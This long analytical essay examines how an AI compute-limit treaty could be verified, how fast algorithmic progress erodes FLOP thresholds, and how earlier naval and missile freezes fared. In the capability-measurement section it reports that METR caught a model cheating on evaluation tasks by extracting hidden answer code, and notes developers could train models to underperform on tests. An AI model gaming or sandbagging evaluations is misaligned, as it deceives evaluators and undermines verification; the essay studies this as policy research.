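Most published estimates of the chance of catching a fully hidden project are given in words rather than numbers. The AI Futures Project considered a secret Chinese programme with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world would have around 200 million. Its members thought inspectors would very likely find one that large, though they were less sure of this than of methods they expect by 2040, such as reliable lie detectors. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a cheat who spread training over many small sites would be highly unlikely to keep it secret. Both groups want an agreement and are judging their own plans,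 so a government would want their confidence tested.

### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors could start visiting data centres as soon as two governments agreed to let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a declared list are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This method can detect declared chips that were later moved, but not chips that were never on the list.

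Some secret violations can be detected only if inspectors have the right to visit unexpected places. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member has ever used this power. Governments seem to find such a demand hard to make, perhaps because it amounts to a public accusation and they would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Demanding an inspection would be even harder under the MIRI draft, because the suspected country can block a visit.

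### What the chips were doing

An inspector who counts 100,000 chips still can't tell whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The usual proposal is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and inspectors check some of the records, then work out whether the unaccounted computing time is enough for a violation. Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this.

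| Check | What it would show or prevent | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of the recorded jobs | Whether the records are true | Needs a computer that both sides trust; a cheat may be able to forge convincing records | Needs more research and a shared site |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did more work than the operator recorded | Small violations disappear in the measurement error | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
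| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether that data fits the recorded jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment beside the chips | In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one related device in under two years |
| Security features inside the chips | What each chip ran | The inspecting side must trust the chip's maker; owners may have to replace older chips | Some features are common, but not secure enough for rival states |
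| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents the groups from training a large model together | Inspectors must be able to watch the wiring | Needs only minor changes to existing technology |

A small measurement error could hide a large violation. Suppose sensors in a data centre with 100,000 chips can measure the total work only to within 5%. The operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips in that margin, and in a year those chips would perform about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 63 times the MIRI limit and about half of the larger run in the example. Re-running jobs could reduce the margin, but only if inspectors can recognise records designed to fool them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

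Slowing the connections between groups of chips avoids much of this difficulty. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model. For a model with one trillion parameters, a full set of adjustments takes about two terabytes, at two bytes each, while a written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a big training run, and the inspectors would not need to see any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

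*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of compute used for training, would probably not be enough. Checking the content of the work would catch more violations, but would again risk exposing secrets. The proposed solution is to analyse the records inside the shared data centre and release only a verdict. Each government would then have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the building, chips or software, which would be difficult when each suspects the other of compromising hardware.

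Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent kinds of check: security features in chips, the data-reading devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified. But they say that until researchers make substantial progress, determined cheats could probably defeat the technical checks. Their analysis covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it gives little reason to expect that the checks would catch anything smaller.

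Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful, saying that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. But they assume strong political will and concede that most of the methods they examined need years of development. The two reports differ more in tone than in substance. An early agreement would have to rely on people inspecting buildings in person, with devices used for some of the work later.

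### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal a hidden project that no meter would detect. Governments already have intelligence services, and they could set up a secure channel for whistleblowers in months. Scher, also an author of the MIRI draft, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families.

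The chance that an insider will report a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each of 200 staff has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 staff it is 18%. Even the 87% figure could be far too high, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them with prison, so their decisions would not be independent. AI could make detection harder, because a project in which AI systems do most of the research needs fewer people and so has fewer potential informants.

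Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors question staff at a facility. Trained liars may deceive inspectors, and polygraphs would not settle whether someone is lying, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Scher still thinks weak signals have some use as a reason to look more closely.

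Using spies is the only check on this list that one country can run entirely by itself, because it requires no permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make electronic spying cheap but flood governments with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. But using these sources' evidence in public could expose them.

### Why research is harder to watch than training

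A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, but much of the research that makes training more efficient needs very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the new methods behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less than the computing power of eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s would perform that many operations in three and a half days. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 of these chips without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

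Research also leaves ambiguous evidence. An experiment meant to make a medical model cheaper may produce a method that works for every model, and the researcher may not know this beforehand. The method can fit in a few pages or in someone's memory, so inspectors who arrive after its discovery cannot remove it.

Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many, though there are obvious civil-liberties objections. Most researchers would also stop if the work became a crime. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

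Even a large fall in research might leave a problem, because a government's secret project would be part of the small amount that continued, and the government could recruit the best people and protect them from prosecution. Scher's estimate is therefore better evidence of how much the world's research would slow than of whether inspectors would catch a state that cheats.

He lists 28 possible measures, some of which he thinks may look undesirable on closer study. Known AI companies could have permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. The companies could register experiments in advance, and several employees from different divisions could periodically sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would have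 to be sure that the company showed the system all its code and that nobody had found a way to deceive the system.

None of these measures can detect a group that nobody knows about. To find such groups, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence, and he considers AI research harder to find than past weapons programmes because it needs so little equipment. If AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors will have to monitor software that anyone can copy. Monitoring software raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, and developers could try to build systems that refuse to help break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of work would probably make such refusals feasible for the AI systems of 2024, but that they would perhaps be extremely difficult to achieve in much more capable ones.

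### Trials that would narrow the disagreement

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat each method. In the most informative trial, a friendly country would let one team set up a hidden site with, say, 5,000 chips, and a separate team would try to find it with only the access that a treaty would allow. The searchers should also investigate some countries with no hidden site, because a team that reports violations everywhere it looks would be useless in a crisis.

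Governments would need to repeat the exercise many times. If the searchers found the site in ten trials out of ten, they could be 95% confident only that their true success rate was above 74%. That would still be well above the 32% or so that deters a cheat in Gan's model. Two successes in ten would weaken the case for any agreement that relied on finding hidden chips. Friendly hosts would be easier to search than a hostile state, so governments would learn more from a failure in such a trial than from a success.

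In another trial, a data centre operator could secretly train a model alongside its ordinary work. Analysts would receive only the meter readings and job records, and would have to identify the weeks that contained the forbidden run. A third team, acting as foreign spies, could look for trade secrets or weak points in the same material. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would look much less severe if the analysts usually found the run and the spies learned nothing useful.

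If the United States and China agreed to exchange chip counts, they could start with a few sites in a third country. A joint team would check each list against the manufacturers' records and then against the chips themselves. A mismatch of 0.1% would suggest that a wider count was possible, while one of 5% would show that the records were not yet good enough for a treaty.

Each government should decide before the trials what success rate it would accept, since the results won't show what rate is high enough. According to War on the Rocks, when negotiators argued in 1963 about how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, neither side got its number from its seismologists.

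## Would a limit on computing power hold capabilities still?

Even if inspectors could prove that no training run had exceeded the agreed number of FLOP, AI could still be improving through better methods. How long a compute limit holds capabilities back depends mainly on how fast those methods improve.

### Why not limit capability itself?

A treaty that banned models above a stated level of ability would need somebody to measure that level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

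The result depends on how one scores the cheating.

| Tasks on which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A treaty with a cap of 50 hours would allow the model under the first scoring rule but ban it under the other two. A developer would also have a reason to train its model to do badly on the test. METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the published text, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

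A single score also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. The scale predicts most results fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. Two governments whose companies have different strengths would each want the treaty to use the test on which the other's models score higher.

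A limit on capability would also apply only after training, when it may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

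One advantage of a compute threshold is that it applies before a model exists. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a moratorium, argued that a cap also works whatever the model's design, because every method of building AI needs computing power. But it acknowledged that a threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got cheaper to build.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

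*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured progress in algorithms by how much less compute developers needed to repeat an old result. In 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Estimates for language models are higher and vary much more, partly because they measure different things.

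*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the commonly cited figure that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. The paper covers 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the main stage of training.

Ho and colleagues use their combined scale instead, with the formula *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training FLOP, *k* the benefit from extra compute and *b* the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168)). But the estimate of *k* used only 12 models. Using the second Llama family alone would give a factor of four, and using the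 latest alone would give about 20. The full range runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls once someone has reached it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score level and about 60 a year in a weighted average. Unlike Ho and colleagues, MIRI includes distilled models, which makes sense for a treaty because a cheat could also train on another model's outputs.

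But MIRI's method is fragile. At one score level, it implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and another model matched it about a week later with far less compute, but the field had not made years of progress in that week. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers train newer models to do well on the tests and that reasoning models use more compute on each answer, but agreed that three times a year was too low. MIRI's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of ten times, with an interval from two to 50.

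OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run within the limit can do so after ln 20 / ln *r* years. The last column gives the same calculation for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Until 10²⁴ FLOP does what took 2 × 10²⁵ | Until 10²⁴ FLOP does what took 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
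|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pre-training only | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, without distilled models | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | MIRI's median for catching up | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average for catching up | 9 months | 14 months |

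GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even the longest period in the third column has already passed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they have improved about 60-fold since then, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would match one of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2023 methods. The MIRI limit would therefore allow more capable models from the start than it would have in 2023. The last column is a better guide to a treaty signed now, because it shows how long the limit would hold back capabilities that currently require very large runs.

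Better methods also make small clusters more useful. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 H100 chips without declaring them. At the speed assumed earlier, these perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Better methods would close that gap in 4.2 years if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, and in 1.7 years if it fell 16-fold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so at the threefold rate the money needed for a given capability falls almost fourfold a year.

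### Would methods improve as fast under a limit?

All these rates come from years in which developers kept building bigger computers, and some of the improvement may have depended on that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer components from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

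Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of modern language models, and they found a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. In the experiments, according to Epoch AI, the transformer needed about six times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

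If they are right, developers obtained much of their measured "algorithmic" progress by buying more compute, and that part would stop once training runs stopped growing. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions concern runs 100,000 times larger. Developers would also keep whatever these changes already give them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, partly because models improved over the past year while training compute grew little. Developers could keep improving their data under a limit.

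Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models and found that methods that help at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while methods that need scale made the smallest models worse. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

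Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that about half of the methods in two models needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 methods needed almost no training FLOP, because they only made existing arithmetic run faster. For the others, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments by 2028, and a cap at that level could start to slow research. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so developers used more compute than this. But researchers who were short of chips would probably waste less.

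Ho and colleagues give the most direct estimate. On their scale, the capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year. With compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. By their conversion to time horizons, a gain of 0.55 units makes the tasks a model can do 7.6 times as long, and a gain of 0.3 would make them about three times as long. A freeze on compute might therefore roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would be larger if part of the 0.3 came from growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

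### Gains that need no large training run

Early reasoning models, which compute for longer when they answer, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute, according to one estimate that Epoch AI lists. Barnett thinks inspectors might have to monitor how models are used if this extra computing made permitted models dangerous, although very long computations may only be practical on large clusters that inspectors already watch. But some harmful tasks are cheap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a paper in which AI models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

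Distillation can save even more training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the original. Under a halt, distillation could bring many developers close to today's frontier without moving the frontier much. A treaty could add the original model's compute to the total, but inspectors would then have to know where the training text came from.

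Developers can improve existing models with better instructions, with search and other software tools, or with a little extra training. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study in which each improvement made after the main training usually had the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. The MIRI draft caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, but that cap does not cover improvements such as better search tools.

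AI systems that do AI research could make efficiency improve faster. If doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each generation of AI researchers produces the next one faster, even on the same chips. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. The Epoch AI essay leans against a runaway acceleration, because new methods may need ever larger training runs to produce gains, but it still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year. After such an improvement, a training run limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁹ today.

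METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. Barnett would want governments to act before any model can, because rules for human researchers would be far less effective once a model could do their work.

### What builds up during a halt

An overhang can build up in methods as well as in chips. Suppose a halt lasts three years, the stock of chips doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, and methods become three times as efficient each year. At the end, developers would have 64 times as many chips and need only 1/27 as much compute for the same result, which together would have the same effect as 1,728 times as much compute. With Ho and colleagues' value of *k*, capability would rise by 0.168 × ln 1,728, or 1.25 units, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

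| During a three-year halt | Multiplier on compute at the end | Possible jump in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both keep improving | 1,728 | 1.25 units |
| Methods stop improving | 64 | 0.70 units |
| Chip production stops | 27 | 0.55 units |
| Both stop | 1 | None |

AI would be no more advanced than if development had never stopped, but governments and safety researchers might have only months to deal with three years of change. The jump could be smaller than the table suggests. Companies barred from training frontier models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want some to run existing models. Many of the new ideas would probably fail once developers tried them at scale.

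Limiting chip production would remove most of the jump, but it would also restrict everyone who wanted more chips to run permitted models.

Governments could also lower the threshold as methods improved. This would hold capability down during the halt but leave the overhang in place. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week, so inspectors would be looking for clusters that nobody had to declare. Under the MIRI draft, a state that gained from the limit weakening could veto each permanent cut.

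Restricting research would slow the weakening of the threshold and shrink the overhang. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take 7.4 years instead of 2.7 before 10²⁴ FLOP could do what had once required 2 × 10²⁵, and methods would improve only 3.4-fold during a three-year halt. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would probably be necessary for any restraint that lasted more than a few months. If so, the simplest compute treaty, which covers chips and FLOP but not research, could delay progress only briefly.

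The parties could also restart in stages, with safety tests before each increase. If every stage doubled the effective compute and lasted three months, using up the 1,728-fold gain would take about 11 stages, or 2.7 years. Staging would work only while the treaty was in force. If the treaty collapsed because one side cheated or walked out, both would probably use everything they had at once. A larger overhang would also make walking out more tempting. The overhang is therefore a serious objection only if the halt might break down before its planned end.

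### How to measure the decay

Existing estimates rely on models that companies happened to train, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute those models used. Governments could pay for a direct test. Each year, several teams would train the best model they could with 10²⁴ FLOP, about what 1,000 H100s can do in a month, while others used the previous year's methods with the same compute. Independent testers would compare the results on tasks that none of the teams had seen. Repeating the test at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would show how much the gains depend on scale. Letting only some teams train on a stronger model's outputs would show how much distillation contributes.

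Epoch AI suggests studying how progress changes when researchers run short of compute. A company could give similar research groups different compute budgets for a year, then test their ideas in larger runs. The results would help show whether the six-times figure, or any other, would still hold under a freeze.

One forecast of how fast the computing power needed for a given score will fall is already due. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on a combined index of tests. MIRI's researcher predicted in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold fall. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³. If the lowest figure turned out to be around 1.3 × 10²⁴, it would fit the older estimate of a threefold fall each year. The scores must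 come from the same version of the index to be comparable, and the result would still be only one case.

A treaty body would also need to notice quickly if progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data and found that it could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. A body that lowered the threshold at every alarm would often do so needlessly. If it waited three months for better evidence while methods were improving 60-fold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by almost two-thirds in that time.

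## Earlier freezes on numbers of ships and missiles

A compute limit would leave developers free to look for better methods. States that tried to freeze fleets and missile forces faced a similar problem, because a rival that cannot add ships or launchers can still improve the ones it has. Russia proposed a freeze in 1899 and the United States proposed one in 1964, but neither was adopted. A naval treaty of 1922 and a missile agreement of 1972 did take effect.

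### Russia's proposal of 1899

In August 1898 the government of Tsar Nicholas II proposed a conference on halting the growth of armaments, and in January 1899 it sent out a circular with its views (White, *The First Hague Conference*). The circular's first item was a fixed term during which no country would enlarge its army or navy or spend more on them, according to the text reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. Russia also wanted to ban weapons more advanced than those already in use, according to the encyclopedia article *Hague Conferences*. Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that Russia wanted to leave existing forces and the balance of power as they were.

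Russia was poor and falling behind. Germany was re-equipping its field artillery with faster-firing guns, Austria-Hungary planned to follow, and Russia had only just paid for new rifles. Russia's finance minister, Sergei Witte, thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level, according to a reference article from EBSCO. A moratorium would have left those states with the weapons they already had, but it would have stopped the gap from widening and saved Russia the cost of the guns.

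At The Hague in June 1899, the Russian delegates proposed no increases in home armies or military budgets for five years, and fixed naval budgets for three. They did not propose inspections. Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, rejected the plan in a speech on 26 June. The Spectator reported that he denied armaments were crushing anyone, called military service a patriotic duty and asked whether Germany had ever been more prosperous. The other delegates "sat thunderstruck", and by the end of the week the magazine considered the plan dead.

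Schwarzhoff also made a better, technical objection than his patriotic one. He argued that the number of soldiers means little unless you also consider their length of service, the reserves behind them, the railways and the fortresses. For example, Russia could have brought its existing troops into action sooner by laying more track towards the German frontier.

The conference agreed on better treatment for prisoners and the wounded and on a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, according to a historian quoted by Econlib. It did not agree on any freeze. In June 1900 the German parliament voted to double the country's planned battle fleet.

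### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned bigger battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or has guns above eight inches in calibre.

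The treaty required Britain, Japan and the United States to scrap every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that it did not allow them to keep, and then froze those that remained.

| | Capital ships listed in 1922 | Their tonnage | Eventual ceiling in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
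| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 |

The ceilings allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so in the long run the United States and Britain could each have 15 battleships of the largest size and Japan nine.

Japanese naval experts wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to turn their Pacific island possessions into naval bases, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Article XIX froze fortifications in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, but not in Hawaii or Singapore. Weapons and Warfare,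 a military history site, notes that this left Japan the dominant military power in its region, and that Britain escaped a race it could not afford. The United States became Britain's equal at sea without outbuilding it.

The negotiators had to decide what counted as an existing ship. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which he considered unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two new ones.

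Apart from these and a few French and Italian replacements, nobody could start a capital ship for ten years from November 1921. A second treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the ban to the end of 1936 (text at NavWeaps).

The governments checked on one another mainly by exchanging information. Each had to report when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and the ship's displacement and main dimensions. No government had a right to inspect another's shipyards. These reports were probably enough for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but an observer can't measure a ship's displacement by looking at it. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out to be well over the 10,000-ton limit.

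Much of the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but not how many a navy could build, and navies began building cruisers of exactly that size. Britain, Japan and the United States failed to agree on a limit in Geneva in 1927 but reached one in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty.

Some of the effort also went into aircraft carriers. The treaty capped their total tonnage but let each country build two especially large ones and use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

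Japan's navy came to resent the treaty's ratio, and in 1934 the government demanded parity. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice that December that it would end the treaty, which lapsed on 31 December 1936. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the old tonnage limit.

### Johnson's offer of 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked the Soviet Union to explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons and the systems meant to shoot them down. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in its declassified history of the Johnson years, says it had first wanted to offer a 30% cut in delivery vehicles without any cut in conventional forces. The rest of the government wouldn't approve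 that offer, and the freeze proposal came out of the argument.

The freeze would have kept each side at its own level. By common estimates, the United States then had roughly 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200. American officials expected the talks to take three or four years, so the American lead might have grown by the time the freeze began.

American officials also struggled to agree on how to check a freeze. The arms control agency was more willing than the Central Intelligence Agency to rely on American intelligence alone. In June the State Department's *Summary of Actions* listed four questions that senior officials had not resolved: what controls to put on launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, which anti-missile systems to include, and whether inspectors needed to survey sites from the air. The plan the Americans presented in Geneva that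 August included inspections on Soviet territory but left the number of inspections open. It did not require the Soviet Union to prove how many missiles it already had.

Soviet negotiators objected that the freeze exempted short-range missiles, would let NATO go ahead with a planned multinational nuclear force, and required excessive inspections. The Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their demand for inspections, but he made no counterproposal. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. In a United Nations record from April 1964, a delegate similarly argued that the American plan for equal percentage cuts would preserve a military advantage, and he asked what would stop a country from offsetting the cuts with more refined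 weapons.

Johnson renewed the offer in 1966, in a message archived by the American Presidency Project. By 1967 the United States was asking only for a "leveling-off" of missile launchers, according to a declassified account from the National Security Archive. Soviet military leaders apparently opposed even holding talks, and the Soviet Union did not agree to negotiate until July 1968. Meanwhile, it had been building missiles as fast as it could. The Defense Department's official history dates that effort from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American nuclear superiority helped force a Soviet retreat.

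### The missile freeze of 1972

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, that froze missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine launch tubes. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet figure included silos still under construction, and Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* later reported that it was 91 higher than the number the Soviet Union actually had.

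Each side could add submarine launch tubes, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by destroying an older launcher for each new one. This capped total launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* explains that the Americans accepted the smaller number because the freeze left out their bombers and the nuclear forces they kept closer to Soviet territory. The Americans were also ahead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which the agreement didn't mention. These allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. The United States had been deploying them since 1970, while the Soviet Union had none in service.

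Under the text reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, known as "national technical means", and there were no inspections. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors when they were used for this, or deliberately hide things from them. A satellite can photograph a silo, so the freeze covered roughly what each side could count without the other's help.

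The agreement let both sides modernise their missiles as long as they did not make a silo more than 10 to 15% larger or convert a silo for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. But the Soviet negotiators would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans made their own statement on the matter, which was not binding, and the Soviet Union later put a much bigger missile, the SS-19, into silos built for light ones. A NATO (1973) paper concluded that, apart from silo size, the agreement put no significant limits on the missiles' qualities.

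| | 1972 | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,358, some under construction | 2,348 |
| American strategic warheads | About 5,700 | Over 10,000 |
| Soviet strategic warheads | About 2,500 | Over 5,000 |

The warhead figures include bombs carried by aircraft. The 1972 figures come from the Pentagon and the later ones from Friel (2012), in a paper written during the talks on the next treaty. Counting methods differ. The Federation of American Scientists puts the American total at about 9,000 in 1973, which would make the later growth much smaller. On that count, most of the American increase came before the freeze could have had any effect.

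The Soviet increase is easier to connect with the terms of the agreement. American negotiators had left MIRVs unrestricted when the United States led in them, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own within three years, in 1975. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the physicist Pavel Podvig, describes the resulting rise in warheads on land-based missiles as the centre of the Soviet modernisation effort. The United States responded with a large build-up of its own.

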